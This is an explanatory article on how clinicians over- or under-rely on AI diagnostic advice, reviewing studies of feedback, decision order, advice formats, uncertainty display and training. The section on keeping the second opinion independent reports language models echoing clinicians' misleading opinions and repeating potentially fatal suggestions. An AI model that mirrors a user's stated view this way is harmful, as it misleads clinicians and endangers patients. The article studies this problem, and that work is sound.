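In a hypothetical set of 100 cases where a doctor and a system disagree, the system is right in 80 and the doctor in 20. The doctor rejects 60% of the correct advice and accepts 60% of the wrong advice, which results in 48 cases of underreliance and 12 of overreliance. The doctor ends up right in 40 cases, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin. Both kinds of error occur at the same rate, and underreliance is four times as common only because most of the advice was correct. The same doctor would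 show more overreliance in an experiment that planted more errors in the advice.

In a hospital with an accurate system, underreliance may therefore cause more wrong diagnoses than overreliance, at least at first. If, with use, the doctor came to accept 90% of all advice, right or wrong, underreliance would fall from 48 cases to 8 and overreliance would rise from 12 to 18. The doctor would be right in 74 cases instead of 40, but would catch fewer of the system's errors.

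### How lost skill would damage calibration

Clinicians can usually notice wrong advice only if they have some independent idea of the right answer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that people who learn to measure and interpret ultrasound images only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. It also says there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

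We can calculate the effect on calibration in a simple case. A system reads 1,000 X-rays, each with a yes-or-no answer, and is right 90% of the time. Its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The table compares a radiologist whose unaided accuracy is 85% with the same radiologist after that accuracy has fallen to 75%.

| Radiologist's unaided accuracy | System's errors that the radiologist disagrees with | Correct answers that the radiologist disagrees with | Chance that the system is wrong when they disagree |
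|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 39% |
| 75% | 75 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 25% |

The less skilled radiologist misses 25 of the system's errors instead of 15. They also dispute more of its correct answers, so a disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the system is wrong. If the radiologist learns this, it is sensible for them to defer more often. Their reliance would then better match the system's accuracy, but they would be a weaker check on it. They would also get less practice, which could lower their skill further.

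Clinicians can therefore become better judges of the advice and weaker checkers of it at the same time. A radiologist may correctly learn that a detector is better than they are, stop forming their own opinion first, and gradually lose the ability to catch its remaining errors. This would do little harm while the detector stayed accurate, but if a new scanner made the detector worse, the radiologist would be slower to notice.

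People may not notice such a decline in themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), lay users practised spotting false news with an AI's help. About 27% said they had improved while their measured performance got worse. If clinicians are similar, asking them whether they still check the advice carefully won't reveal whether they can still catch its errors. A test with the AI switched off would be more informative, as long as it included the kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

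## What has been shown to improve clinicians' reliance?

Hospitals can change when clinicians see a system's advice, how the advice appears on the screen, and what clinicians know about the system's track record. Clinicians rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. No tested change has clearly made them better at one of these without making them worse at the other. Many trials could not have shown such an improvement because they reported only overall accuracy.

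### Statistics on past performance

Clinicians seldom find out how often a system is right, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy, who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist read 75 cases. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer with any suspected tumour outlined, and confirmed or changed their diagnosis.

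At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page of statistics from the first round. It showed their accuracy with and without the AI's help, the AI's own accuracy, and how many of their changes of mind had been right or wrong. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then read 100 cases, half of them repeats, and this time the AI's answer was on the screen from the start.

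In the first round, the radiologists kept most of their correct diagnoses when the AI's differed, but they ignored most of its corrections. They were right in 63.2% of readings alone and 66.2% with the AI's help, while the AI was right in 69.3%. Its diagnosis differed from their first one in 181 of 600 readings and was correct in 109 of these. According to the published counts, the radiologists switched to the correct diagnosis in 29 of the 109 (27%) and kept their own correct diagnosis in 64 of the other 72 (89%).

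The table compares the two rounds. The first two rows are calculated from the study's counts and include readings in which the radiologist would have agreed with the AI anyway. The accuracy and time figures are for the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds.

| | First round: own diagnosis first | Second round: statistics, then AI shown at once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers followed | 333 of 416 (80.0%) | 496 of 608 (81.6%) |
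| Wrong AI answers rejected | 64 of 184 (34.8%) | 61 of 192 (31.8%) |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Median time per case | 145 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The radiologists followed both correct and wrong advice slightly more often in the second round, and their accuracy did not improve. Their agreement with the AI rose from 75.5% to 78.4%, but the AI was also more accurate on the second set of cases, which alone would have raised agreement to about 76.5%.

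The study can't show the effect of the statistics alone, because the order of diagnosis and advice changed at the same time. Seeing the AI's answer first may have made the radiologists more likely to accept it, while learning that the AI was wrong in three cases out of ten may have made them less likely to. The two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of statistics (shown or not shown) and advice (before or after the radiologist's own diagnosis).

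The statistics may also have been too general to help, because they did not separate kinds of case. In the exit surveys, radiologists complained that the AI did badly with tumours in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. With separate accuracy figures for each zone, they could have checked whether this was true and seen where to be more sceptical.

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' final answers by majority vote. The vote was right in 55 of 75 cases in the first round, compared with 52 for the AI, and in 75 of 100 cases in the second, compared with 76 for the AI. This benefit was small and inconsistent for a method that needs eight specialists.

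### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Clinicians who decide before seeing the AI's advice have their own answer to compare with it. The trial *From Tool to Teammate* tested this order with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. It randomly assigned groups of physicians either to consult the AI from the start or to answer first, then consult it and revise.

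Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who started with the AI scored 85%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. But physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

The AI scored 87% when working alone, so physicians had more to gain by accepting its advice than by resisting it. The trial did not report separately how they handled correct and incorrect advice. Answering first did not stop the AI from making some answers worse. Among physicians who did so, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

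Other evidence favours having clinicians form their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. In skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, both lay people and primary care physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, according to Columbia University's account. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when the suggestion came with a written explanation. The researchers had not expected the order to matter so clearly for experienced clinicians.

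These findings are compatible because the better order depends on the system's accuracy. If the system is very accurate, requiring clinicians to decide before they see its advice might lose more correct diagnoses than it saves. Deciding first is more useful when the system is less accurate or is newly used on images from a new scanner.

Clinicians who decide before consulting the AI also leave many of their own errors uncorrected. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who diagnosed first and then consulted an AI corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, depending on the doctor. They also abandoned some correct diagnoses.

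At the other extreme, a system can offer advice while the clinician is still talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested software that listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses as they went on. The study reported a sign of overreliance, which is a particular concern with early suggestions because they can affect which questions the doctor asks.

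A study of kidney and pregnancy care does not provide evidence on this question, because no participant judged the same patient before and after seeing the AI's advice. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, compared an "AI-first" group with a "human-first" group among 16 clinicians and trainees in China. These names refer only to the order of two blocks of cases. The AI-first group assessed five patients with the AI and then five others without it, and the human-first group did the reverse.

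Starting with the AI made no visible difference to trust, which averaged 5.19 out of 7 in one group and 5.18 in the other, though a study this small could have missed a moderate effect. The clinicians found the work less demanding with the AI and were more confident in their assessments (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.29 without it). Accuracy, measured for only eight of them, rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which could easily be due to chance. Because confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy, these results are not evidence that the clinicians relied on the AI any better.

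### Keeping the second opinion independent

Language models complicate the advice to decide first, because clinicians often include their own opinion in the prompt. The model may then repeat that opinion, and a physician could mistake the repetition for independent agreement. In *From Tool to Teammate*, GPT-4 often repeated the clinician's opinion despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

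In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after reading either an expert's opinion, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading opinion that left it out.

When shown the expert's opinion, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it from the opinion. When shown the misleading opinion, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o but barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro, which was set to reason for longer. Models also repeated dangerous suggestions, with GPT-4o including 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially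 fatal.

The simplest safeguard is for the software to record the clinician's answer but send only the patient's details to the model. The clinician still decides first, and the model can't copy the answer. If the clinician does share an opinion with the model, saying how unsure they are may help. In the simulations, prompts that expressed the clinician's uncertainty restored the accuracy that three newer models had lost to misleading opinions, and kept the benefit of expert ones. Lopez and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so it is not yet known whether these safeguards would improve physicians' decisions.

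### One recommendation or several options

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 228 American critical care physicians, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They found that a single recommendation was not the format most likely to cause overreliance, even though it leaves the clinician only to say yes or no.

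The physicians chose treatments for patients with sepsis, which can cause dangerously low blood pressure. They decided how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, which five sepsis experts had rated from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

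The AI found 100 similar patients in hospital records and compared death rates under each treatment. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what doctors had done, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers chose six complex cases, so much of the advice was poor.

Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice but decided one randomly chosen case without advice. The last column shows an estimate of how often physicians would have made an optimal choice if they had always followed the advice.

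| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid. This was the only statistically significant difference among the three formats. None of the formats differed significantly from having no AI, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). The evidence that the two formats differed was strong when Sivaraman and colleagues counted optimal choices (p = 0.002) but borderline when they used the full 7-point ratings, as they had originally planned (p = 0.049).

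Physicians did better than the recommendations by adapting them. For example, if the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might agree about the fluid but add a vasopressor, which is one step away from the recommended plan. When the advice was poor, plans one step away were much more likely to be optimal than those further away, and physicians who saw a single recommendation chose them in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI. When the advice was good, they chose such plans less often than physicians without AI (21.3% compared with 48.7%).

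The physicians still showed some overreliance. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. They also chose a good treatment less often when the AI listed it among the options to avoid.

The finding about adaptation needs confirmation. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the increase in plans one step away from poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Adaptation helps only if the best treatment is close to the recommended one. If the AI recommended draining fluid from a patient who needed a litre more, a compromise would still be wrong.

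The experiment also shows why scoring clinicians only on whether they followed the advice can be misleading. A physician who keeps the sound half of a recommendation and changes the rest would count as having rejected it.

A list of options may work better if all of them are reasonable. Medical Economics (2025) describes a trial that showed physicians either one alternative to a patient's current treatment or up to four. Researchers, not an AI, had chosen the alternatives and matched them for risks and benefits. Physicians who saw more alternatives were more likely to change the treatment, particularly when the choice was between renewing an opioid prescription and switching to a safer painkiller. In the sepsis experiment, the options could contradict each other, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

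### Prompts that force reflection

Some designs make people think before they can accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it or commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with lay people in a 2021 experiment, which Sivaraman and colleagues cite. They found that the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

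The sepsis experiment also tried to prompt reflection by showing one group of physicians a list of risky options to avoid. The researchers expected them to think again if the plan they had in mind was on the list. This group made the fewest optimal choices, and 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Across all groups, only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. A plain recommendation that the physician disagrees with may therefore prompt some of the reflection that designers hope to force.

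Another approach is to have the AI criticise the clinician's reasoning as well as its own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI compared its analysis with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on each. Of the 43 physicians who answered before the AI did, 14 asked it no further questions, but all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its response.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' scores. The critique may explain the better result in the later trial, but so may the participants' experience with AI. About a third of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. To isolate the critique's effect, researchers would have to give similar physicians the same AI advice with and without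 the critique. The software also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases in which physicians had answered first.

Reflection takes time. In the prostate study, radiologists spent about two minutes making their own diagnosis in each case, then about 21 seconds more looking at the AI's answer. Physicians in *From Tool to Teammate* averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they started with the AI. That difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and was no longer easy to explain by chance. Clinicians can spend an extra minute on a difficult diagnosis, but not on every X-ray in a queue of forty.

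### Showing how certain the system is

A system that displays its uncertainty could help clinicians decide when to rely on it. Suppose a system shows high confidence on 800 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 95% of them right. It shows low confidence on the other 200 and gets 70% right. Someone who always followed it would get 900 right. A radiologist who gets 85% of each group right unaided would get 930 right by following the system on the first group and using their own judgement on the second.

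The gain depends on the radiologist doing better than the system on the X-rays where the system is unsure. Those X-rays are probably hard for people too. If the radiologist were right on only 70% of them, the total would be 900 again. The displayed certainty also has to be accurate, and it may become inaccurate when patients or equipment change.

Displaying uncertainty has had mixed results with clinicians. It seemed to help the pharmacists who checked pill bottles judge each recommendation separately, but it made no difference to trust in the 2024 melanoma study.

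The most relevant results come from the experiment in which 227 radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk on the experiment by one of its researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average they did no better with its help. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident, and it worsened their performance when its prediction was uncertain.

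Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they are unsure. This would remove much of the harmful advice and save time. But a radiologist who is confidently wrong would get no warning, and the optional consult button in the Kenyan clinics has the same weakness. In the cases that the AI reads alone, nobody could reject its errors. The proposal needs a trial that counts the errors in each of these groups.

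### Training

Training could teach clinicians that AI in general makes mistakes, or show them where a particular product fails. Nearly all the research is on general training.

General AI training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. As NEJM Clinician describes it, they worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically important mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower.

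Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation, because all its participants had also had AI training. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to assign it at random and then test both groups with correct and wrong advice. They would need both kinds because a course that only taught suspicion might help physicians reject wrong advice but also lead them to reject correct advice.

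Medical schools have also begun to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise where second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot. The students had not yet started hospital placements, so they had little medical knowledge to help them spot errors.

None of these trials tested training on a product's known errors. A hospital could test it by showing half of its radiologists 20 nodules that its detector had missed behind the heart, and giving the other half a general talk of the same length. Both groups would then read new X-rays with the detector. If the training worked, the first group would find more of the nodules that the detector missed behind the heart, and would still follow its correct advice about the rest of the lung.

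### What happens after the first session

Most of these experiments lasted one session, usually about an hour or less. In the prostate study, the radiologists came back after at least a month, but they saw the statistics only once, just before the second round. So the study can't show whether the effect of feedback lasts or whether regular reports would work better than a single one.

The effects of the other measures could also change with time. A prompt to reconsider might make doctors think in the first week, but by the tenth they might click through it automatically. Conversely, the options that frustrated the sepsis physicians might become less confusing after a month of use.

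The clearest sign of change over a longer period comes from a field study in primary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A language model called AI Consult checked clinicians' work during visits and raised a red alert when it found a serious problem. The researchers interpret a fall in how often the first check of a visit was red as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. They saw the same effect when they looked only at how clinicians recorded patients' histories, so better histories leading to better diagnoses could not fully explain it.

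Some of the change may instead come from clinicians learning to write notes that don't trigger an alert they see every day, without treating patients any differently. Even if clinicians did make fewer mistakes, this would not show that they had become better at recognising the AI's mistakes. To show that, the researchers would also have to track how often clinicians acted on false alerts in the first month and in later months.
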